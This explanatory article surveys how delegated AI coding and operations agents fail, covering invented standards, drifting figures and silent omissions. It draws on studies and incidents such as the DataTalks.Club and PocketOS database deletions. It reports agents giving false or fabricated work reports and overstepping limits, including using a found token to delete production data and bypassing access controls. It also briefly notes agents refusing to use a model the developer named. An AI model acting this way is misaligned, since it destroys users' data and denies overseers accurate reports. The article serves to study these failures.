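# How AI coding and operations agents fail in everyday work: invented standards, drifting figures and silent omissions

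## What delegated agents do, and three ways their work goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a delegated task over many steps. It edits files, runs commands, queries databases and calls other services, then reports what it did. Agents are most established in software development, through products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but companies also use them for operations work such as reconciling records, compiling reports, updating support tickets and deploying new versions of a service. Some of their failures make the news, as when an agent erases a company's database. Many others are easy to miss because they are dull. An agent may cite a rule that nobody set, give a total that differs from the sum of its own table, or skip six items out of 120 without mentioning it.

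### How a delegated task runs

A task starts with a request, sometimes a single sentence. The request goes to a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, returns their results and controls what goes into its input. The model only turns input into output, so it can act on real files only through the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a harness controls, including which tools the model may call, when validation runs and when the work may stop. Harnesses differ a good deal on these points. Some offer web search and can start helper agents, as *SkVM* (2026) notes, while others offer little beyond reading files, writing them and running commands.

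The basic cycle is much the same everywhere, and *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) breaks it into steps. The harness loads its standing instructions and list of tools, then assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the conversation has grown too long, and repeats the cycle.

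Nothing in that basic cycle compares the agent's final answer with the files. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) found some form of runtime control in all six coding harnesses it examined, but the controls it describes serve other purposes. Claude Code asks for confirmation before a destructive action, and SWE-agent, a research system, imposes limits and a fixed format on each action. A company that wants the final answer checked has to arrange that separately.

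The context is the text that the model has in view when it chooses its next step, and its size is limited. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a gradual loss of recall as the context grows, which occurs in every model but is steeper in some. Near the limit, the harness compacts the context by having the model summarise the history, and the work continues from the summary. Claude Code also carries over the five files that the agent opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. For example, an agent could lose a £50 threshold that it read once, in a policy document at the start of a long job.

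Subagents, helper agents that each handle part of a task in a separate context, add another layer of summary. A subagent may process tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and return only 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent may then write about documents that never entered its own context.

An agent needs in writing much of what a new employee would learn by asking around. Teams put it in standing instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness can load at the start of every session. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. One called his team's instruction file its most important asset. Most of the others steered their agents mainly through the request itself, and found it hard to judge how much to spell out because the agent's context often lacked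 things that were obvious to a person. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. Models have improved since those interviews, but requests still leave gaps to fill.

An agent finishes by writing a work report, its own account of what it did and found. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this is often the main account of the work that anybody reads, because developers rarely follow each action. Other agents also depend on it when they resume a task in a fresh context. The trajectory is a fuller record that holds every message, action and tool result, but it can run to hundreds of pages. The source of record is the file, database or system that determines what is true. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying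 evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but it is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

A statement in a work report is unfaithful if the records contradict it or do not support it. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, an agent might say a fix works without having run it, and the fix might work. Yang and colleagues count such a claim as unfaithful anyway, because the reader assumes the agent established it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in more than a third of the reports they sampled.

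### Why code often has tests and operations work often does not

Software is convenient to delegate because it can be tested by running it. Developers commonly keep a test suite, a collection of small programs that exercise the code and fail visibly when it doesn't work correctly, and they rerun it after every change. Anthropic calls software straightforward to evaluate because one can check whether the code runs and the tests pass. Tests have limits. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository. Still, the suite already exists, someone other than the agent usually wrote at least part of it, and running it takes almost no effort.

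There is no such suite for reconciling one month's invoices. The job is done once, on data that nobody has processed before, and the finance department doesn't already know the right total. The correct answer also depends on the company's own rules, which may be written in a policy document or known only to the person who wrote the request. Deployment falls between these two cases. A service can report on its own health, but Yang and colleagues describe an agent that declared a fix live based on a healthy result from the previous version.

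Errors in this kind of work also tend not to stop it. A program that would crash on a misspelt function name will keep calculating with a misread invoice amount. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a group of agents that reconciled nine invoices with recorded expenses and matched eight. Reviewing agents caught several errors in the code that extracted the data. The paper calls these errors insidious because the later reconciliation steps would have run on them without raising an exception.

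A company can build automated tests for operations work, such as scripts that compare row counts or recompute totals. But an accounts department often has to devise these checks after it has started using an agent, whereas a software team often has them already.

### An invented example: 120 supplier invoices

In a made-up example, a company asks an agent to reconcile 120 supplier invoices with their purchase orders, the documents that record what the company agreed to buy and at what price. The agent produces a table with one row per invoice, followed by a three-sentence report.

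| Sentence in the agent's report | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| "All 120 invoices are reconciled." | The table has 114 rows. The agent skipped six scanned invoices. |
| "The total is £482,300." | The amounts in the agent's own table add up to £478,900. |
| "Nine invoices exceed the standard 5% tolerance." | Company policy has no such tolerance. It requires a flag on every mismatch above £50. |

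Each sentence reads well by itself. "All 120" matches the number in the request, which is what a manager hopes to see. The total is specific and believable, and it is off by only £3,400, or about 0.7%. The sentence about the tolerance may be the most reassuring, since it suggests that the agent applied a professional norm and found a few manageable exceptions. Accounts departments do use tolerances, and 5% looks ordinary.

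The sentences also don't contradict each other. To find the faults, a reader has to check each sentence against a different document: the folder of invoices, the table, and the company's policy. A person could do this in minutes, but nothing in the wording prompts anyone to do it.

Nothing in the records supports the explanation that the £3,400 discrepancy is the value of the six missing scans, and an agent that skipped the scans may never have had their amounts. Even a plausible explanation for a discrepancy needs to be checked.

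Using a 5% tolerance instead of the policy's £50 limit changes which invoices get flagged. The two limits coincide only on an order of exactly £1,000. The invoices in the table average about £4,200, and 5% of an order that size is £210, so a £150 mismatch would pass even though the policy requires a flag. On a £600 order, 5% is only £30, so a £40 difference gets flagged even though the policy allows it. The nine exceptions are therefore the invoices that are more than 5% out, and readers can't tell from the report how many are more than £50 out.

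### Invented standards, drifting figures and silent omissions

The example contains one case of each. These categories are a practical way to group errors by the kind of comparison that exposes them, and researchers classify them differently.

An invented standard is a rule, threshold, convention or requirement that the agent applies or cites although nobody set it. It usually starts from a gap in the instructions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of real coding sessions, describes agents that settle an underspecified request with a plausible choice the developer did not intend. It distinguishes this from a "default-driven override", in which the agent follows its usual practice despite a preference the developer stated. The 5% tolerance could be either, depending on whether the policy document was ever in the agent's context, which the report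 leaves out.

Agents would close the gap by asking questions, but models ask fewer than they should. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built agents for business tasks, including reviewing supplier invoices against contracts and company policy. A simulated business user first described each task broadly and gave specifics when asked. Across seven tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5, uncovered 65% of the relevant requirements, while human participants uncovered 83%. The humans had help from an AI assistant, and the study tested building an agent rather than reconciling invoices directly. Still, a builder that never learns a requirement must either leave it out or substitute something else.

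A drifting figure is a number that changes between source, working file and report, or between versions, without a reason in the data. A total that rises because a late invoice arrived has not drifted. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14, when the folder held 10. The files were real, but the agent had also written the wrong count into a file that tracked the project's state, where later sessions could read it.

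Accounting offers a closer parallel to the £482,300. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of synthetic source documents and asked for journal entries (the individual bookings) and a final balance sheet. It scored both the balance sheet each model reported and one that a ledger program computed from the model's own entries. For DeepSeek Chat, the computed sheet was right in 47.3% of cases and the reported one in 6.7%. Three other models showed gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. So these models often reported a wrong balance sheet even when their entries were good enough to produce the right one. None of the six is among today's strongest models, and an agent with a spreadsheet could use it to do the adding, though that helps only if the agent copies the spreadsheet's total into the report.

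A silent omission is a required item, step or condition that the agent leaves out without saying so in its report. The nearest category in Yang and colleagues is overstated completeness. In one of their examples, an agent had to put a dropdown list of domains on a web page. It changed one form and the code behind it, built the program successfully and reported that all changes were in place, but separate controls on the same page still had plain text boxes. If the invoice agent had written that it could not read six scans and had reconciled the other 114, the job would still have been incomplete, but the report would have been sound and someone could have opened the six files. The same applies to the tolerance, because a reader can correct a guess that is reported as "I found no threshold, so I used 5%."

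The definitions compare a statement or a result with a record, so they don't depend on intent. They apply equally whether the cause was a lost detail, a careless script or something worse.

### Wrong answers and unauthorised actions

A plain wrong answer is a different fault. Suppose the agent misreads £1,530 on an invoice as £1,350, enters the wrong amount in the table and adds the table up correctly. The table and the report agree, the agent followed the right rule, and it left nothing out. Only checking the invoice would reveal the mistake. Tang and colleagues call the coding equivalent faulty implementation, in which the agent attempts the right task and gets it wrong. The two kinds of fault can occur together or separately. Yang and colleagues observe that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and give a false account of a successful one.

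An unauthorised action is one that nobody asked for or allowed. An example would be the invoice agent paying the 105 invoices it had not flagged. Tang and colleagues found agents that treated a question meant for discussion as permission to change the code. In a very small number of cases, agents did damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Companies can limit this kind of harm by restricting what the agent has access to. Restrictions do little to prevent the errors in the invoice report, because the agent only needed to read a folder and write a table, and it had permission to do both. If the company's payment system then pays every unflagged invoice, those payments are all authorised.

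## Incidents reported by companies and developers

Much of what the public knows about agent failures comes from the people affected, through blog posts, posts on X and complaints on software projects' public issue trackers. The best-known accounts describe destroyed data. Two of them, from February and April 2026, are detailed enough to follow step by step. In both, a command affected much more than the person in charge expected.

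### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code to move the website of a second project to Amazon Web Services (AWS). He manages his AWS systems with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to configuration files. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. If that file is missing, Terraform proceeds as if none of those resources exist.

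In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev traces the trouble to his decision to add a new project to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. This saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month, but the agent had advised him to keep the two apart. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform started to build everything again. When he saw a long list of new resources, he stopped the agent and told it to identify the duplicates so that it could delete only those. While it did that, he fetched an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it.

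When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file replaced the new one, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletion with its current method and would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the state file. It explained that Terraform had created these resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. This reasoning was sound for the duplicates, but the state file now listed the live course platform, and the command removed its database, network and servers.

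Grigorev had read the explanation, found it logical and let the command run. He then opened the course platform and found it was down. The command had deleted the database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS support found a copy that he could not see from his own account. He had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS restored the copy 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups outside Terraform, tests every day that one of them can be restored, and reads Terraform's plan himself before running any command.

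In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he added that the agent was running with its permission prompts switched off, and that he had explicitly told it to leave production alone and to show him a list before deleting anything. He blames the process that let the agent reach production, not the agent itself.

Short retellings leave out the swapped state file, which the destruction depended on. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the loss. With the new state file still in place, the same command would have removed only what Terraform had just created. Grigorev could have caught the swap by checking what Terraform was about to remove.

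### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent did this with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion happened on 24 April and took nine seconds.

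The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. According to The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*, it found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to make the deletion. The token allowed more than the company had realised. The deleted storage volume held both the live data and the recent backups. Crane complained that Railway's service had not asked for confirmation or warned that the volume contained production data.

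Some rental firms could not find records for customers who had arrived to pick up a car. Crane said the loss covered new sign-ups and three months of reservations, as 6abc reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS first restored an older, partial backup, and several articles end their account there. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. Railway also announced changes to its deletion policy.

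The agent's later statement, which became the most quoted part of the story, described its mistaken assumption as a guess about a staging volume. Staging is a test copy of a system, where a deletion should not harm customers.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against guessing, worded with an expletive. Newspapers called this a confession. The Verge was more careful, warning readers in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

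A model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by continuing the text in its context. When Crane asked, that context probably held the company's rules, the record of the commands, and a question that presupposed something had gone badly wrong. An apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely continuation of such a text. Another model could have written much the same apology from the session log alone, without access to whatever produced the earlier command.

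The confession may still be accurate, but it doesn't identify what went wrong. The agent could have misread a label, lost a detail when its context was compacted, or never looked up which systems used the volume. It could have written "I guessed" after any of these errors, and each needs a different remedy. The trajectory is better evidence because it shows whether the agent ran a command to check what the volume held.

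Some agents have given false explanations of their own failures. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. One agent excused a skipped step by claiming that it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it did not have. Another rewrote part of a data collection system against the user's instructions, and the new code crashed. The agent first explained the crash with a made-up change history, and later wrote that it had tried to blame the user. The later explanation is probably nearer the truth, but its humbler tone is not evidence for it. The evidence against the first explanation is that the change history was false, which the developer could establish from the project's own records.

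### Failures that set off no alarm

In one of the GitHub cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure on Microsoft's Azure service for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services that already existed. It did not check the size of the data or the price, and it gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400, for an environment that should have cost about $30. The database alone would have cost $2,250 over those six months.

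This is close to an invented standard, because nobody had asked for an enterprise-grade database. The setup worked, so the developer had no technical reason to look at it again. The error came to light through the Azure bill, and if the oversized default had been free, it might have stayed in place for years.

According to a report from 30 September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service by adding new code without changing any existing code. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the change and that a comparison of the old and new files showed no differences. The differences were still there, and rerunning the comparison would have shown them in seconds. The agent had also added a software library without checking that it would run on that service, which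 brought down the production system and forced an emergency rollback. The developer lost several hours.

Errors can also survive in published documents. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on agentic AI in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, the report made false claims about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, found the errors, and the Financial Times verified them. All four organisations disputed the report's claims about them.

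City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that GPTZero also judged that only five of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, and classed 40 of the titles as fake. The Decoder describes most of the citations as loose paraphrases, so some of those 40 may be garbled references to real articles. GPTZero has a commercial interest in findings like this. The four disputed case studies are firmer evidence than the citation count, because a newspaper checked them and each organisation knows how it uses AI.

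GPTZero attributed the errors to AI, and The Decoder suggests careless use of AI search, but the coverage does not establish what caused them or whether an agent wrote any of the text. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, KPMG said that it was investigating and that it expects its staff to validate content and verify sources. A month earlier, its competitor EY had withdrawn a report on loyalty programmes that appeared to contain fake footnotes. KPMG's report was public for about eight months. Any of the four organisations could have quickly refuted the passage about itself, but readers without that inside knowledge had little reason to doubt it.

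Cases like the invoice example, with a named company, a wrong figure and the records behind it, are hard to find. One anonymous account describes a company whose analytics agent made up figures for three months. It would closely match the invoice example if true, but nobody has verified it, and outsiders can't without the company's name. Companies have little reason to publish such episodes. Al Hasan and Biswas note that their own data, which come from public projects, probably underrepresent business use and incidents that companies resolved internally.

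### 547 failures reported on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues, or problem reports, from the GitHub pages of 13 widely used coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues looked relevant, cutting the pool to 789. Human annotators then read those and confirmed 547 as safety failures, defined as unintended harm during ordinary use with no attacker involved. The annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first author's labels on two validation sets of 30 and 39 issues.

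An incident can carry more than one label. The seven most frequent that bear on agents' conduct and reports are these.

| Category | What qualifies | Incidents out of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | The agent breaks an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Destructive operation | The agent permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 |
| Authorisation bypass | The agent gets around an access control | 100 |
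| Contextual forgetting | The agent loses track of the state of the work and overrides earlier constraints | 89 |
| Deception | The agent claims an action or investigation without evidence that it took place | 86 |
| Fabrication | The agent also forges evidence, such as a log or a data field | 53 |
| False assurance | The agent presents flawed or unverified work in an authoritative tone | 50 |

In the study, "deception" and "fabrication" describe visible patterns in the output and don't imply intent. These two categories and false assurance overlap heavily with what Yang and colleagues call unfaithful reporting. The three total 189 labels, so they cover at most about 35% of the incidents, and less if any incident carries more than one of them.

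Both counts are imprecise. The main table lists 86 incidents of deception in total, but a second tally, which sorts agents' behaviour by type of task, lists 133 instances in bug fixing and explanation tasks alone. The two evidently count different things.

The study also compares the incidents with published research, using 185 papers on the safety of AI-generated code selected from 68,816 papers at 22 academic venues. None of the 185 covered destructive operations, authorisation bypass, deception, fabrication or false assurance, while ten covered copyright violation, which appeared in only one GitHub incident. The search covered papers up to the end of December 2025, so it missed the 2026 studies of agents' sessions and work reports. Until then, researchers had studied the code that models write much more than what agents do and report while writing it.

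The evidence on causes is thinner. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 incidents to a failure to prioritise instructions, in which the agent puts the main task ahead of a constraint such as "do not modify the database". They attribute another 122 to agents satisfying a substitute for the real goal, such as making an error message disappear. But public reports seldom include a step-by-step record of the agent's actions. Al Hasan and Biswas separated faults of the model from faults of the surrounding software for only 15 incidents, assigning nine to the model and six to the software. They also quote agents' admissions in support of their explanations. One agent wrote that it had been taking shortcuts by commenting out code (disabling lines without deleting them), but this admission adds little to the evidence of the disabled lines themselves.

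Some of these failures may already be rarer. Reports of contextual forgetting peaked at 22 in September 2025, then fell every month, reaching five in January 2026. The authors think models with longer contexts may be the reason but cannot confirm it, because many reports don't record which model was in use.

### 255 bugs that need both a model and a harness

Silent errors often arise from the interaction between a model and the software that runs it, called the harness. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that appear only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. The researchers collected 32,373 issues from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They discarded issues that were not bugs, did not involve a call to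 a model, or had too little discussion to analyse. Two of them reviewed the remaining 3,037 issues by hand and identified 255 bugs of this type.

The largest group was 108 silent errors, in which the agent appeared to work normally and gave a fluent answer, but the result was wrong and nothing alerted the user. There were also 71 crashes, 34 cases that showed a raw error message, 33 loops in which the agent kept repeating an action, and nine hangs.

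In one silent error, Codex had edited several files in a Java project when the harness compacted the conversation into a summary that left out the edits. Codex then acted as though it had just started, wrote a new plan and waited for the user. A user who saw it stop could easily have thought the job was finished. In another case, Codex said it had tested a web page by starting the program, opening the browser's developer tools, clearing the network log and inspecting a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of it calling them. An agent built with CrewAI returned what looked like web search results without running a search.

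An omission can occur even when the model makes no mistake. In one Gemini-CLI case, the model wrote a valid description of a code change, with some words between backticks, the slanted marks programmers use around code. The harness passed the text to the command line, which treats anything between backticks as a command, and those words vanished from the description without notice. A better model would not have prevented this. In another case, the model returned an empty response, often after reading a large set of files, and the harness dropped the user's latest request without notice and carried on.

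Whether anyone notices a fault also depends on how the harness handles it. Silent errors made up 56 of the 82 bugs in Codex but only five of the 47 in LangChain. LangChain often stops with an error when the model's output doesn't have the expected form, which makes the fault hard to overlook. Ignored instructions seldom trigger such an error, since the model can disregard an instruction and still return well-formed text. Of the 67 cases of ignored instructions, 54 were silent, as were 18 of the 20 cases in which the model made up a statement about what it had done or seen.

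Made-up statements are also hard to get fixed, and only one of the 20 led to an accepted change in the harness. In one case, Codex told the user that it was continuing to work and would return with results, but its turn had already ended and no work followed. A user proposed that the program announce when a run stops unexpectedly. The developer answered that little could be done apart from training a better model.

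### Why destructive cases crowd out silent ones

A good case report can prove that a failure happens and sometimes show how. Grigorev's account does both, because he could trace the deletion to one replaced file. The Codex testing report also does both, since the harness had no record of the tool calls. A company that uses similar tools can use such a report to check whether the same sequence could occur in its own systems.

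That company can't estimate from case reports how likely the sequence is. The 547 incidents were selected from complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without a complaint. Bug fixing and system setup account for over 65% of the incidents, but developers may use agents more for those tasks than for others. Al Hasan and Biswas say that their data can't be used to estimate the probability of failure for a task. They also write that the risk of catastrophic failure scales directly with an agent's autonomy, but they would need those probabilities to support that claim.

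The selection also favours certain kinds of failure. Before an incident becomes public, somebody has to notice it, connect it with the agent and decide to write about it. With a deleted database, all of this happens within hours, because the website is down and the owner needs help. The Azure database was noticed only after six months, through a bill. A total that is off by 0.7%, like the one in the invoice example, may never be noticed. Chen and colleagues narrowed the selection further for the two coding agents by keeping only issues that had a linked code change or comments from at least three people other than the reporter, but silent errors were still their largest group.

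Severity is skewed in the same way. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 incidents as high or critical, while Tang and colleagues studied ordinary coding sessions and found hard-to-reverse damage in very few cases. People rarely open a GitHub issue about a small problem they have already fixed. To estimate how often agents go wrong, researchers need a sample of sessions that includes the ones nobody complained about.

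## What developers object to in real coding sessions

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 session logs of developers working with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. Unlike public incident reports, which begin with a complaint, the logs were collected whether or not anything had gone wrong. The researchers searched them for places where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and kept 16,118 such episodes, about 78 for every 100 sessions.

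The study calls these episodes misalignment. It counts an error only if the developer objects to it in the conversation, so it leaves out errors the developer fixed without comment or never noticed.

### Whose sessions these are

The logs come from two public collections. SpecStory is a tool that saves a developer's chats with an agent as text files in the project folder, and some developers publish those files on GitHub along with their code. These published files supplied 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 sessions come from an early release of the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Its developers let a tool called Entire record their work with command-line agents.

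Many of the projects are small and new. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier collection of SpecStory chats that covers only agents built into code editors. Of its 1,300 projects, 67.3% had a single contributor and 90.8% dated from 2025 or later. The median project had 15 commits (saved sets of changes) spread over four active days. SWE-chat is skewed differently, with about 16% of the sessions in its September 2026 version coming from the project in which Entire develops its own software.

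Neither collection covers private company code. A lone developer on a month-old project usually knows what every part should do, and so can spot errors more easily than a manager who receives work on a system that other people built.

### How a model found and labelled the episodes

The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4, to read the 20,000 sessions because there were too many to read by hand. It read each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth message may only make sense in light of an instruction in the third. The researchers cut the middle out of the agent's long messages but kept the developer's messages complete. For each episode, the model wrote a short description and attached quotations from the log.

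This first pass produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. The model had flagged behaviour that the developer never complained about, and had marked steps as skipped because the chat didn't show them. In a second pass, the model compared each description with its quotations and rejected 46% of the records. It then labelled the remaining 16,118 by symptom, cause, damage and resolution. The researchers checked each stage against human judgement.

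| What the model had to do | How the researchers checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report only genuine episodes | Two experts reviewed 200 records | 93% were genuine |
| Find all the visible episodes in a session | Two people rated 30 sessions from 0 to 2 | Average of 1.77 |
| Name the symptom | Comparison with 100 expert-labelled records | 84% correct |
| Name the cause | Same 100 records | 72% correct |
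| Rate the damage | Same 100 records | 64% correct |
| Tell whether the log shows a resolution | Same 100 records | 96% correct |

The study's counts of symptoms are therefore more reliable than its findings on causes or damage. People also find causes and damage hard to judge, and the two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases and on the damage rating in 71%. The findings don't seem to depend on the choice of model. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, and the mix of symptoms was similar.

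### Seven kinds of objection

About 30% of the episodes carry more than one symptom label, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Symptom | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer constraint violation | Asked for a minimal change to let one database column hold empty values, the agent sets up a full migration procedure | 38.33% |
| Misread developer intent | Asked to divide a long list into pages, the agent makes it load endlessly as the user scrolls | 26.95% |
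| Inaccurate self-reporting | The agent reports that all ten parts of a task are in place, and the feature then fails when the developer uses it | 22.58% |
| Faulty implementation | A new test expects the year 1961 where the existing function returns 1936 | 17.82% |
| Wrong project diagnosis | The agent blames outdated hosting settings for errors that are in the project's code | 11.56% |
| Self-initiated overreach | Asked why a slide is in landscape format, the agent changes the format of the presentation | 10.20% |
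| Operational execution error | The agent joins two commands with a symbol that the developer's command line doesn't accept | 2.87% |

Many of the violated constraints concern how the agent should work. Developers told agents to stop asking for confirmation, to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark tasks as done only after approval, and some agents did not comply even after several reminders. Other violations were much more serious. When one developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, the agent changed the settings of Cognito, Amazon's login service, in a way that destroyed existing user data. It then tried to make another change that would have deleted the user accounts again.

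That case also shows that the label can be applied loosely. Under the labelling rules, it covers only instructions that the developer stated literally, but according to the published description, the agent should have inferred this constraint once the data loss was visible. The study explains little about why agents break constraints. It attributes 73.68% of these episodes to "instruction-following failure", a category for cases in which the agent ignored a clear instruction and nothing more specific explains it.

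According to the labels, 44.10% of misread-intent episodes began with an underspecified instruction, one that could mean several things. In the example with the long list, the developer had only asked whether the page could be paginated. After the agent made its change, the developer asked how to get to the next page, and the agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually. The developer could see the misunderstanding at once because the result was on the screen, but an agent that fills a gap in an accounting request leaves no such visible sign.

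*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September 2026, gives some independent support for this part of the ranking. Respondents also reported stepping in when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than requested.

Inaccurate self-reporting means that an agent claims success that did not happen, claims actions it did not perform, or exaggerates how much of the work it covered. Exaggerated coverage is close to a silent omission, but the study gives no separate count for it. In the example from the table, the developer had asked the agent to go through a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent said it had done a full review and that everything was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address, and the program failed because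 the database lacked the column for it.

In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also violated a constraint. Typically, it reported that it had met one of the developer's conditions when it had not. The cause is unknown in 48.17% of the self-reporting episodes, because the log shows the false statement but not what led to it. Yang and colleagues later started their audit of work reports from 1,221 of these annotations.

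The 22.58% is a share of objections, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 per 100 sessions. Baumann and colleagues also cite a finding by the research organisation Transluce that agents oversold their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. One session can contain several episodes, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold difference. The two analyses probably use different thresholds for calling an optimistic summary false.

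### Where invented standards would appear

The study has no separate category for invented standards or drifting figures. An invented standard could fall under several of the causes it lists, three of which are near matches.

The category closest to an invented standard is the default-driven override, in which the agent follows usual practice over a stated preference. It accounts for 2.44% of episodes. Developers asked for scripts with as little code as possible, and agents added checks for unusual inputs even though the data was already validated. Some agents also refused to call a model that the developer had named, because their own outdated knowledge did not include it. In these cases the agent behaved as if a rule existed, but the label applies only when the developer had said otherwise, so it does not cover rules that the agent made up where nobody had stated a preference.

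Underspecified instructions account for another 15.36%, and could also explain the 5% tolerance in the invoice example. But most of the guesses agents make to fill such gaps are not invented standards. Endless scrolling, for example, is a design choice that the agent never claimed anyone required.

The remaining candidate for an invented standard is scope overreach, at 9.47%. In these cases the agent understood the request but did more than the user asked, such as adding infrastructure or restructuring code. This is an invented standard if the agent treated the extra work as required, but the labels don't record whether it did.

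The three shares add up to about 27%, but this isn't an estimate of invented standards, because it includes thousands of ordinary guesses. It also leaves out any invented standards that no developer objected to, and any among the 26.85% of episodes whose cause the model could not determine.

### Costs and corrections

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost time and some trust in the agent, but the project suffered no damage. In 8.44%, the agent damaged something that was easy to restore, most often the code it was working on. In only 11 episodes did the agent cause damage that was hard to reverse. In one, it finalised a software release without confirmation, and in another it downgraded core packages in a system for training models. In most of the 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do.

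These figures are less exact than they look, because the model did worst on the damage label. In the repeat with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of hard-to-reverse cases stayed below 2%. Severe damage is rare in both analyses, but 2% of 16,118 episodes would be over 300 cases instead of 11.

The low level of damage also depends on developers checking the agents' work. If an agent falsely claims to have finished a feature and nobody tests it, the broken feature could reach customers. Testing it first limits the harm to wasted effort. Tang and colleagues similarly warn that developers will find constant review harder to keep up as agents take on longer tasks with less supervision.

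Only 9.33% of episodes (1,504) have a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99% (about 45 cases). The outcome of the remaining episodes is unknown. Many of those problems may have been solved, since developers tend to tell an agent only when something fails.

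The study's design pushes the 91.49% figure upwards. An episode normally enters the data because a developer objected, so mistakes that an agent fixes before then are usually left out. The figure therefore can't show how often agents catch their own errors. Self-correction was most common after malformed commands, which the command line immediately rejects with an error message, whereas a false statement in a report triggers no such message.

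Objections also tend to recur from one session to the next. After a session with at least one episode, the next session on the same project had a 51.9% chance of containing one, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Unsolved problems that carry over could explain this, but so could differences between developers, since some probably complain more readily than others.

### Agents in an editor and on the command line

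The study separates agents that run inside a code editor, such as the standard version of Cursor, from agents that a developer starts on the command line, such as Claude Code. Developers tend to work with an editor agent in small steps and hand larger tasks to a command-line agent.

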